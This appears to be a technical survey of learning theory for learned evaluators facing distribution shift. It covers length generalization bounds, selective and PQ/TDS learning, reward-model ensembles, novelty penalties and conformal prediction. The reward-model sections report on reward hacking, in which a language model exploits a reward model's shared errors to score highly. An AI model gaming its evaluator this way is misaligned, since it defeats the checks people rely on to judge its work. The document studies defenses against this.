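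with a number of examples of order (d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²). The weight ratio r now covers the features of h and of the rule with the lowest joint error. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this one contains no discrepancy over the whole class, so changes in irrelevant features do no harm. But λ, which takes target labels to estimate, is still there.

Poor overlap magnifies the effect of label errors. Suppose a sparse rule is right about every proof, but human judges err at random on 5% of them, the rate Dekoninck and colleagues inferred for their own judges. Measured against the judges' labels, the best possible rule has a 5% error in both training and the target, so opt is 5% and λ is 10%. With r = 1, the bound on disagreement with the judges is 15% plus ε. With r = 1/8, the bound exceeds 100% however much data is added.

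Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the link between sparsity and transfer with US census data. They trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using 81,451 people in California, and tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The model computes a weighted sum of up to 711 data columns, and a penalty during training sets some of the weights to zero. These are averages over five runs, with both income groups counted equally:

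| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 164 | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 164 and 702 columns were equally accurate in California, but the 702-column model did almost ten points worse in Texas, which a held-out test in California could not have revealed. The best number of columns was around 100, so using far too few was harmful too, and finding the best number required labels from Texas. Aaronson and colleagues found that the denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. They present this as an association, not a test of the theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which features the correct rule uses.

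### Judging longer inputs than any in training

Evaluators often score candidates longer than any they trained on. Training never produces these candidates, so their weight ratio is zero. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training inputs must be for a learner to get every longer input right. In their idealised setting, the learner receives the correct verdict on every string of 0s and 1s up to length N, has unlimited computing time, and must find a rule that is right for strings of every length.

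A *minimum-complexity learner* tries possible programs in order of increasing complexity and returns the first that agrees with all the training labels. Complexity here can be any reasonable measure, such as program length.

In the worst case, no learner can succeed with shorter training strings than this one needs. Let N(c) be the smallest length such that any two different functions of complexity up to c disagree on some string of at most that length. If the training strings are all shorter than N(c), two of these functions can fit the same data, and any learner fails for at least one of them. If the training data include all strings up to length N(c), every wrong function of complexity up to c contradicts some label. The correct function has complexity at most c, so the first program that fits must compute it.

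N(c) is small for one important class of rules, those computed by finite automata. A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For example, an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can accept exactly the strings that contain an even number of 1s. Chen and colleagues prove that for n ≥ 2, the labels (accepted or rejected) of all strings up to length 2n − 2 determine the rule of an n-state automaton. For n = 10, these are the 524,287 strings of length 18 or less. There are about 10²³ ways to connect ten states and choose which of them accept, but only one rule fits all these labels, so it is also right about strings of a million symbols.

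The proof counts the symbols needed to tell apart the n states of the smallest automaton for the rule. A continuation of the string separates two states if it leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. The empty continuation separates the accepting states from the rejecting ones, which makes two groups. Each time we allow continuations one symbol longer, at least one group splits, until every state is alone. If a step before then split nothing, no later step would either, so the automaton would have duplicate states and would not be the smallest. Continuations of up to n − 2 symbols therefore separate all n states. Reaching any state takes at most n − 1 symbols, and following a transition from it takes one more, so adding the continuation gives a total of at most n + (n − 2) = 2n − 2.

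The impossibility proof does not apply here because f′ is no longer in the class. A rule that agrees with f up to length 18 and reverses every verdict after that needs more than ten states, since the automaton would have to count the symbols it reads.

### Where no computable bound exists

A *context-free grammar* is a list of rewriting rules that generate strings. Grammars can describe patterns that finite automata cannot, such as brackets nested to any depth. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable bound on the training length exists for context-free grammars, meaning that no program can take the complexity of a grammar and return a length that is always sufficient.

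They argue that such a program could be used to decide whether any two grammars generate the same strings. This problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every pair. Given two grammars, one could take the complexity c of the more complex one, compute the sufficient length for c, and test both grammars on every string up to that length. Testing one string is routine. Any disagreement would show that the grammars differ, and complete agreement would show that they are equivalent, because the length is enough to distinguish any two grammars of complexity up to c that generate different strings. The program that computes the length therefore cannot exist.

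A sufficient length exists for each c, because only finitely many grammars have that complexity and any two inequivalent ones differ on some finite string. So the minimum-complexity learner eventually finds the right grammar, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 for a broad range of classes. But the necessary length grows faster than any function a program can compute. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that a computable bound exists whenever equivalence is decidable.

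Similar limits apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Theorists use C-RASP, a small programming language that counts symbols and compares the counts, to model what transformers can compute. For a simple group of one-layer programs, Chen and colleagues show that training on inputs up to a length of order T² is enough, where T is the largest constant in the program. They also give a bound for some two-layer programs.

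*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable length bound covers all two-layer programs. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, Yang and colleagues construct a two-layer program that accepts only strings encoding a solution, so it rejects every string if the equation has none. A computable length bound would therefore let an algorithm decide whether any given equation has a solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve it. The result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, whose two-layer programs cannot add constants and so cannot check, for example, that brackets never nest more than four deep.

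Real hardware stores numbers with a fixed number of bits. For transformers that round all their calculations to fit, Yang and colleagues find a computable bound, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network, and they show that this growth is unavoidable. With 20 bits, a transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2²⁰ (about a million) copies of the letter *a*, so on every shorter string it gives the same answer as a transformer that rejects everything. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) finds that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training examples also grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that the full C-RASP language is too broad for numerical bounds.

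These are worst cases for a learner that must be right about every string, however long. Users of an evaluator may be satisfied with high accuracy at ten times the training length. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define such partial success. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers remained accurate from length 50 up to 150, or from 40 to 500, but their accuracy always declined once the strings were long enough.

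### Smooth scores

Some evaluators output a number, such as a predicted binding strength, instead of a verdict. For these, a strong form of smoothness can take the place of a short program. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies *holomorphic* functions, which extend to complex numbers and equal a convergent power series around each point. The values of such a function on any interval determine its values wherever it extends. Having derivatives of every order is not enough to guarantee this. The function that is 0 up to x = 1 and e^(−1/(x−1)) beyond has them, yet it is identical to a constant zero on all training data between −1 and 1.

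With finite, noisy data, the difficulty of extrapolation depends on distance. Take one variable, with training inputs between −1 and 1 and target inputs between −ω and ω. The relevant measure of distance is

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1),

which is 1 at the edge of the training range, 2 at ω = 1.25 and 3 at ω ≈ 1.67. A number ρ measures how far the function extends into the complex plane. Polynomials of degree n can approximate the function on the target range with an error of order n(ζ/ρ)^n, which shrinks only if ζ is less than ρ. For ρ = 4, each additional degree roughly halves the error at ω = 1.25, but removes only about a quarter of it at ω = 1.67.

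Raising the degree n also amplifies noise, by a factor of up to about nζ^n. At degree 10, this bound is about 10,000 for ω = 1.25 and 590,000 for ω = 1.67. To keep the fit stable, Adcock and colleagues cap the amplification at about √k, where k is a budget they can choose. The error then falls roughly as k^(−0.5) at ω = 1.25 and as k^(−0.13) at ω = 1.67. Halving the error takes four times the budget at the nearer distance and about 200 times at the farther one.

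Their main theorem is about functions of many variables, where the function must be smoother in later variables than in earlier ones. The training inputs are spread evenly over a box in which every variable runs from −1 to 1, and the target can be any distribution on a larger box, from −ω to ω. Apart from noise and logarithmic factors, the largest error on the target falls as m^(1−1/p), provided that

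ζ(ω) < (1 + s)^(p/(2−p)).

Here s measures the overall smoothness of the function, and p, which lies between 0 and 1, also reflects how quickly the function becomes smoother from one variable to the next. A smaller p means faster learning but a smaller box. For s = 7, p = ½ gives errors that fall as 1/m for any ω below 1.25. With p = ⅔, the box can extend to 1.59, but the errors fall only as 1/√m. As p approaches 1, the limit on ω rises towards 4.06 and the rate of improvement falls towards zero.

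A modest increase in ω can make the training box a tiny fraction of the larger box. With 100 variables and ω = 1.2, it takes up only about one part in 83 million of the larger box's volume. The guarantee still holds, and within the permitted range errors fall at the same rate as on the training distribution, though the constant in front depends on ω. Later variables can go much further beyond their training range if the function becomes smoother in them quickly enough. In one of Adcock and colleagues' examples, variable i may range up to i^b, so with b = ½ the hundredth variable can reach ten times its training range. If the function's roughness in variable i also falls off as i^(−3), starting from a small enough value, errors fall at close to m^(−0.75), compared with m^(−2) on the training distribution.

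With measurement noise of up to 0.001 and p = ½, the theorem guarantees accuracy of order 0.01 at best, however many measurements there are. The procedure behind the theorem is also impractical because it would have to fit a huge collection of polynomials and pick the best. The neural networks in the theory are specially constructed to imitate those polynomials, but Adcock and colleagues also tested more standard networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow. In both experiments, the error kept falling as the training data grew, but more slowly outside the training distribution than on it.

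### Knowing that the correct rule is simple

A sceptic can accept all these theorems but still ask how anyone would know that their assumptions hold, since a complicated f′ fits the training data as well as a simple f.

Chen and colleagues make this difficulty precise by considering a learner that may answer "pass" until it has enough data, but must be right whenever it returns a rule. No such learner exists even for the class of rules that accept only finitely many strings, because after any amount of data the correct rule might accept one more string that is longer than all the others. For finite automata, such a learner exists if it is given the maximum number of states, which cannot come from the data. For the class of two-layer transformers with no computable bound, Yang and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm can decide whether it has seen enough data.

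Data can at least show that an assumption of simplicity is false. If the labels are reliable and no three-feature rule fits them, the correct rule uses more than three features. If a three-feature rule fits thousands of labels, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is evidence only that the rule matches the correct one on the training distribution.

Developers can also allow a margin for error. Someone who expects the correct automaton to have ten states can plan for 20, which raises the training length from 18 to 38 and the number of strings to about 550 billion. Sparse rules need far less extra data. With 1,000 yes-or-no features to choose from, allowing a rule to use six instead of three raises the requirement from 2,900 examples to about 8,400. But the guarantee then depends on the joint distribution of up to twelve features, and the spare features make rules like XOR possible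 again.

Another reply is that a learner can benefit from the simplicity of the correct rule without knowing how simple it is. The minimum-complexity learner can find the right automaton without knowing its number of states, and Adcock and colleagues' procedure works even when the function's smoothness in each variable is unknown. An evaluator can therefore be accurate far from its training data for the reason the theory gives, but its developer can't calculate an error rate without knowing how simple the correct rule is.

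Knowledge of the subject is a better basis for trust. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many families of differential equations are holomorphic in the equations' parameters, so an engineer who trains a model to predict those solutions can know this before collecting any data. Formal proofs also have a simple standard of correctness, but its rules are explicit enough that a program such as Lean can apply them without a learned evaluator. Trust is harder to justify for informal proofs and research ideas. In the XOR example, x1 stood for validity itself, but a real checker receives text, and an argument's validity doesn't depend on only a few words. The correct standard may be simple in terms of some features that a network could compute, but these theorems do not identify such features or show that training will find them.

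## The case for evaluators that may decline to judge

An evaluator that must judge every candidate has to guess when its training data don't determine the answer. If it may answer "I do not know", it can judge only the candidates for which the data do determine the answer. Proponents would use a learned evaluator on any target distribution, because it can decline to judge candidates when it has no basis for doing so. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies the idea to systems that learn by imitation, notes that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either structural assumptions or permission to leave some inputs unanswered.

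### Answering only where the remaining functions agree

The basic method keeps every function in H that fits all the training labels and gives a verdict only where they all agree. If H contains the correct rule f, then f is one of them, so any verdict they all share is correct. The evaluator then never makes a mistake on any target distribution, but it may decline very often.

In the earlier interval example, when the correct interval is 3 to 7, the remaining functions all reject a candidate measuring 12, so the evaluator can safely reject it too. When the correct interval is 3 to 15, the functions disagree about that candidate, so the evaluator declines to judge it. The evaluator also declines to judge any long proof if all four rules that fit the short proofs remain.

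Requiring complete agreement can be too strict. If every training example is rejected, a narrow interval could still fit between any two neighbouring measurements. The remaining functions then disagree about every new measurement, and the evaluator declines to judge any of them, even those from the training distribution.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by tolerating a few errors and using unlabelled candidates from the target. In the example, the correct interval must lie inside a single gap between neighbouring training measurements. So if the evaluator declines to judge the target candidates in any gap that holds more than k of them, and rejects all the others, it makes at most k mistakes on those candidates.

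### PQ learning: declining single candidates

Goldwasser and colleagues call their general version *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the target distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled candidates from Q. It returns an evaluator that accepts, rejects or declines each candidate. For any P and Q, and any correct rule in H, the evaluator must satisfy the following condition with probability at least 1 − δ:

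(share of P that it declines) + (share of Q that it judges wrongly) ≤ ε.

The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially with 1/ε and 1/δ.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, begins with a function h that fits all the training labels. It then searches H for another function that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, counting only disagreements on candidates it has not yet declined. If it finds one, it declines every candidate on which the two functions disagree, then repeats the search until no such function exists. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

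When the search stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the target sample, because otherwise f itself would be a suitable alternative and the search would continue. The algorithm also never declines a training example, because every alternative agrees with h on all of them. So with enough examples, the region it declines is probably rare in P.

For n labelled examples, n unlabelled candidates and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator declines at most ε* of P and judges at most 2ε* of Q wrongly, where

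ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For the interval evaluators, reaching an ε* of 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 2.5 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled candidates. Under the ordinary PAC theorem, 16,600 labelled examples were enough for 1% error on the training distribution. The difference is mostly because the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes no learner can avoid this faster growth.

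The guarantee also depends on H containing the correct rule. If the best function in H is wrong on a share η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the target distribution and its rate of declining on the training distribution will both be below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Random labeling mistakes by the judges are less harmful, since extra examples can compensate for them. But if every function that fits the labels makes the same mistake, the evaluator will make it too instead of declining.

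### Why the learner needs target candidates

Someone who finds one candidate that an evaluator misjudges can submit slightly altered copies of it until they fill the target set. Each copy may look like an ordinary training example, so no study of the training data can solve this problem. Unlabelled target candidates help because they show how concentrated the copies are, which is the only suspicious sign.

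Goldwasser and colleagues tested classifiers that may decline to judge on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and made 3,000 copies of it with a single pixel slightly altered. The copies made up half of a test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to decline from training data alone, had an error rate of 76.8% on this test, compared with 0.8% on a test that mixed in capital letters. A simpler method did well on both tests. It trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and declined to judge any image that this classifier marked as clearly from the test set.

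That shortcut does not always work. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with points in a plane, where H contains the rules whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. The training data contain only two opposite points, u and −u, and the target data also contain another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the evaluator should decline to judge the new pair. But every line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no function in H can separate the new pair from the old one. Kalai and Kanade solve this by first splitting the points by predicted label. Each half then contains one old point and one new point, which a function in H can tell apart.

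### How much the evaluator may decline

PQ learning limits how often the evaluator declines candidates from P, although its users care about candidates from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues chose this because no general limit for Q is possible. What they can prove is that

share of Q declined ≤ share of P declined + total variation distance between P and Q.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, in which case the bound allows the evaluator to decline every target candidate. If the function class is rich, the evaluator may have no better option, because the earlier impossibility proof shows that any verdict outside the training region could be wrong.

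When the target and training distributions partly overlap, a second bound is more informative. Among target candidates at most Λ times as common in the target as in the training distribution P, the evaluator declines at most Λ times the share it declines in P. In the geometry contest, Λ is 100, so an evaluator that declines 1% of its training distribution might decline the entire contest. To guarantee that it declines no more than 5% of the contest, its developers would have to reduce the training share to 0.05%.

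The error guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it limits wrong verdicts as a share of all target candidates, including those the evaluator declined. If that limit is 1%, up to 5% of the verdicts may be wrong when the evaluator judges 20% of the candidates, and all of them may be wrong when it judges only 1%. Developers can at least measure the share of candidates declined without needing target labels, and choose a smaller ε if that share is high.

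The evaluator may therefore give no verdict on a new kind of candidate, however good the candidate is. That is acceptable when a person can examine whatever the evaluator declines to judge. But such an evaluator is much less useful to someone who built it to find promising research ideas unlike any in its training data.

### TDS learning: refusing a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser kind of refusal, known as *TDS learning*. The learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled target candidates. It then either refuses the target distribution as a whole, or certifies it and returns an evaluator that judges every candidate. There are two requirements:

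- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner certifies the target, its evaluator's error there is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the training and target distributions are the same, the learner certifies the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness must hold for every target distribution, but completeness applies only when the target matches the training distribution. A learner may therefore refuse a target that differs very slightly from training, even if its evaluator would have done well there. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) report in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier TDS algorithms could refuse even when the total variation distance was far smaller than ε. The paper's new algorithms tolerate a distance of the order of ε, but at a permitted error of 5% they still need not certify a target made up mostly of new kinds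 of candidate.

One TDS method compares the *moments* of the training and target data, which are averages of the features and of their products. If any low-degree moment differs noticeably between the two, the method gives no verdict. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the verdict. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close on the target. The method works for rules that lie between two such polynomials, one just above and one just below.

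If no function in H is perfect, the error bound again includes the joint error λ. Klivans and colleagues show that no TDS learner can then guarantee an error below the order of λ.

### The two kinds of refusal are equally hard

A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner. It measures the share of target candidates that its evaluator declines to judge and, if that share is small, certifies the target and guesses on the declined candidates. In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved the less obvious converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. If an efficient TDS learner for a class works with every training distribution, it can be used as a component of an efficient PQ learner for the same class.

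The construction runs the TDS learner on both samples. If the learner certifies the target, the PQ evaluator can judge every candidate. If it refuses, it can distinguish target batches from training batches, because it would almost certainly have certified a batch from the training distribution. The proof turns this ability into a test for single candidates.

Suppose the learner examines batches of 1,000 candidates and certifies 99% of training batches but only 49% of target batches. If we replace the members of a training batch with target candidates one at a time, the chance of certification falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by at least 0.05 points. With suitable choices for the other 999 members at that step, the learner becomes a test that can identify which distribution a single candidate came from, with accuracy slightly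 better than chance.

The algorithm then sends each candidate through a long sequence of such weak tests, choosing each test based on the results of earlier ones. This divides the candidates into regions. The evaluator declines to judge in regions where almost all the candidates come from the target. It can give any verdict in regions where almost all of them come from training, because few target candidates are affected. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner certifies the local mixture and supplies a function for judging it.

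Standard methods of combining weak tests would not be enough, because they reweight the candidates as they go, and a function that does well on the reweighted target may do badly on the original one. If the target is instead divided into regions, the errors in the regions add up to the overall error.

Because of the equivalence, a known hardness result for PQ learning also applies to TDS learning. A *conjunction* accepts a candidate if it has every feature on some list, and ordinary PAC learning handles conjunctions easily. But Kalai and Kanade showed that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which accept a candidate if it satisfies any one of several conjunctions. Whether DNF formulas can be PAC learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem. Kalai and Kanade also showed that PQ learning is equivalent to *reliable learning*,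 which keeps one kind of error near zero, as in verifiers that must never accept a faulty proof.

Conjunctions are a special case of *halfspaces*, the rules with a flat boundary, because a candidate satisfies a conjunction exactly when it has enough of the listed features. TDS learning of halfspaces is therefore at least as hard as TDS learning of conjunctions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues conclude that TDS learning of halfspaces to error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning a rule that accepts a candidate only when about 1/ε halfspaces all accept it. No efficient method is known for PAC learning such a rule, even with only two halfspaces.

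These results concern computing time. With unlimited computing, polynomially many examples are enough, as Rejectron's bound shows. Assumptions about the training distribution can also remove the difficulty. If the training features follow a Gaussian distribution, Goel and colleagues' PQ learner for halfspaces in d dimensions runs in time d^(O(log 1/ε)), which is polynomial in d for any fixed error ε. It allows any target distribution, but few training collections of proofs or molecules have Gaussian features.

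### Asking for labels avoids the hardness

Klivans, Patel and colleagues also prove that halfspaces become efficiently learnable under any training distribution if the learner can choose points and query their labels. The learner makes all these queries before it receives any target candidates.

Suppose the boundary of a halfspace passes through the origin, and w is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The learner draws points from a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin and queries the label of each, +1 or −1. It multiplies each point by its label and takes the average. The parts parallel to the boundary cancel, so the average points almost exactly along w.

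Suppose this estimate ŵ is within 0.05 of w. Then for any candidate x, scaled to length 1, ŵ·x differs from w·x by at most 0.05. Suppose also that the evaluator gives a verdict only when ŵ·x is at least 0.10 from zero. In those cases w·x has the same sign as ŵ·x, so the verdict is correct. The evaluator declines to judge only candidates close to the boundary.

However, a training distribution might place nearly all its candidates close to the boundary. The algorithm therefore stretches the space so that a reasonable share of them lies away from the boundary, judges those, and repeats the procedure on the rest until it would decline to judge at most a fraction ε of P. If the estimates are accurate, which happens with high probability, every verdict it gives is correct on any target distribution.

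The algorithm must be able to query any point in the space. Klivans, Patel and colleagues note that earlier work proves a similar guarantee requires exponentially many queries if they must stay within a fixed distance. For a proof checker, many of the queried points would be combinations of feature values that no actual proof has, so a human judge would have nothing to grade.

### Disagreement among reward models

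Developers can't list every parameter setting of a large neural network that fits its training data, so they train a few evaluators and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such ensembles as the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models. The evaluators usually start from different random parameters, and sometimes also train on different samples of the data.

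Reward models trained in similar ways can still score the same response differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on a single language model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. They gave different scores to the same responses in all four parts of RewardBench. But all ten relied on the same underlying features, so a misleading feature could affect them all.

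*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. Neither kind eliminated *reward hacking*, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors, because in some cases every member made similar errors.

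Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Suppose J evaluators use a common scale, each has errors with mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the variance of the J scores around their average. The same formulas give an effective number of independent evaluators, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). With ten evaluators and σ² = 1:

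| Correlation of errors | Effective number of evaluators | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The last two columns always add up to σ², so if each evaluator's errors stay the same size, less disagreement means a less accurate average. Adding evaluators cannot fix this. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of even an unlimited number of evaluators is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. A rule that declines whenever the evaluators disagree would give the most verdicts in the bottom row, where the average is least accurate.

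Evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal a mistake that all the evaluators share, because if a candidate's true quality were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. For example, if ten evaluators each give a long but faulty proof three points too many, their scores are the same as if the proof were three points better and they had not made that mistake. Detecting a shared mistake requires an outside measure of quality. A single stronger evaluator is not enough, because its own random errors would look like a mistake shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures with independent errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate learned judge.

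### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Several reward models cost more to train and run than one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and lower its score for responses that look unusual. They take the reward model's internal features for a response and train a second, smaller network to predict them. This predictor sees typical responses during training, so a large prediction error suggests that a response is unfamiliar. The adjusted score is

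reward − λ × (squared prediction error),

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the joint error. The predictor needs example responses but no human judgements of them.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest score. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on that model's answers to GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They tested on GSM8K, on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

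| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell as the search grew, a pattern also seen in studies of reward overoptimisation. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two less familiar collections, adding the reward model's scores to the penalty made the selection worse.

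Accuracy depended on which features the predictor had to match. At N = 512 on GSM8K, the best accuracy was 74.9% when the predictor matched the output of a random network, compared with 81.0% in the same series of tests when it matched the reward model's features. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely but selected slightly worse responses, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

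In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also broke the required format, so part of the benefit may come from preferring answers in the usual format. A correct solution by an unusual method could lose points for the same reason. The penalty only changes the ranking, so the system still returns an answer when every candidate is poor. A developer would have to add a cut-off to let it decline.

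An error that is common among typical responses gets little or no penalty, because the predictor is trained on the language model's own answers, right and wrong. If the reward model also scores such an error highly, the adjusted score will be high too. Yu and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that true quality depends only on certain familiar directions in the feature space, and that the reward model is exactly right about those directions. Under these and other simplifying assumptions, the penalty provably improves on plain best-of-N selection.

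Developers often keep a language model close to its starting point while training it on a fixed set of preferences, expecting this to make later training against a reward model safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models this conservatism can instead increase reward hacking during that later training.

### Margins of error for designed candidates

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any evaluator that outputs a number. Suppose a laboratory has measured 99 proteins that were not used in training and compared each measurement with the evaluator's prediction. If a new protein comes from the same source, its prediction error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. With probability at least 90%, it is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors. An interval extending that far on either side of the new prediction will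 contain the new measurement at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor evaluator, but its intervals will be wide.

The ranking argument fails when a designer has chosen the new protein for its high predicted score. We can correct for this by weighting each protein by how often the design procedure produces it relative to the original source, if we know that ratio. We then find the smallest error such that the measured proteins with errors up to that size hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new protein's weight, but the 90% does not, because the new protein's error is unknown.

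Suppose each of the 99 measured proteins has a weight of 1. If the new protein has a weight of 5, the total weight is 104, and the interval must use the 94th smallest error. At a weight of 11, it must use the largest error. Above 11, the measured proteins make up less than 90% of the total weight, so no finite interval is enough and the method in effect declines to judge.

Design adds another complication, because the designer uses the trained evaluator to choose new proteins, which makes them depend on the training data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues addressed this in *Conformal Prediction under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022). Their method works out how the design procedure would have changed if the new protein had swapped places with each training protein in turn, and sets the weights accordingly. The coverage guarantee then holds even for the evaluator that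 guided the design.

The guarantee still requires the correct weights. If every designed protein contains a mutation that none of the measured proteins could have had, the correct weight is infinite, and so is the interval. A developer who estimates the weights from other features may miss this and get a narrow interval. If the evaluator overrates the mutation, it will overrate all the designs, and every measured value may fall below its interval, instead of the one in ten that the guarantee allows to fall outside.

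## The case for fresh labels where the evaluator is used

Measuring a few of the designed proteins would show that the evaluator overrates the new mutation. Fresh labels also get around the earlier impossibility proof, because a single labelled candidate from the region where its two rules disagree eliminates one of them. People who favour fresh labels would therefore keep correcting an evaluator on the candidates it receives, rather than assume that its original training carries over.

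If the target distribution stays fixed and someone can label a random sample from it, the ordinary PAC theorem applies, with the target in place of the training distribution. But using an evaluator often changes the target distribution. A language model whose proof fails a check will generate a different one, and labels on the old proofs may be a poor guide to the new ones. Two papers on evaluators that check reasoning step by step work out what labels are needed then.

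### Three goals for a checker of arguments

Balcan and colleagues consider a checker that reads a problem and an argument of up to T steps. It accepts or rejects each step given the steps before it, and accepts the argument if it accepts every step. They assume that some function in H judges every step correctly. The number of training examples the checker needs depends on what it has to achieve.

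*Accuracy on random arguments* is the least demanding goal, and the ordinary PAC bound for finite classes applies to it. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the number of examples grows with d log T, so longer arguments require few additional examples. But meeting this goal does not guarantee accuracy once a generator starts revising its arguments in response to the checker.

*Soundness on every argument, learned from complete sets of solutions*, does give that protection. The checker must accept every correct solution and reject every other argument for all but a fraction ε of problems. It is trained on random problems, each with all its correct solutions, which a reference solver provides. Balcan and colleagues assume that each problem has at most k solutions and that the set of possible steps is finite.

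The same PAC bound gives the number of training problems, even though each problem has a vast number of faulty arguments. In the proof, a problem's solutions form a tree that branches wherever two solutions diverge. Every faulty argument leaves this tree at some step, so a checker that rejects every first step off the tree rejects every faulty argument. A computer can list these first steps and mark them as faulty without a human judge. A function that makes any mistake on a problem therefore makes one on the examples derived from that problem. Each random problem then has at least an ε chance of exposing a bad function, and the ordinary PAC proof works with problems in place of arguments.

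If a problem has three solutions of 20 steps each, and there are 1,000 possible steps, it yields at most about 60,000 derived examples. When the steps are sentences in ordinary English, there are far too many possible steps to list.

If a checker is sound on 99% of problems, a generator can make any number of attempts at those problems without getting a faulty argument accepted. But the checker also rejects valid solutions that the reference solver would not produce.

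*Soundness learned from single solutions* is the goal when problems have too many correct solutions to list. The learner receives one random correct solution per problem and no faulty arguments. For most problems, the checker must reject every faulty argument and accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct solutions. The number of training examples needed can now be proportional to |H| instead of its logarithm.

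### The intersection algorithm

To achieve this last goal, Balcan and colleagues adapt the earlier method, which gives a verdict only where all the remaining functions agree. Their one-sided checker accepts a solution if every function that fits the training solutions accepts it, and rejects it otherwise. Its only possible mistake is therefore to reject a correct solution.

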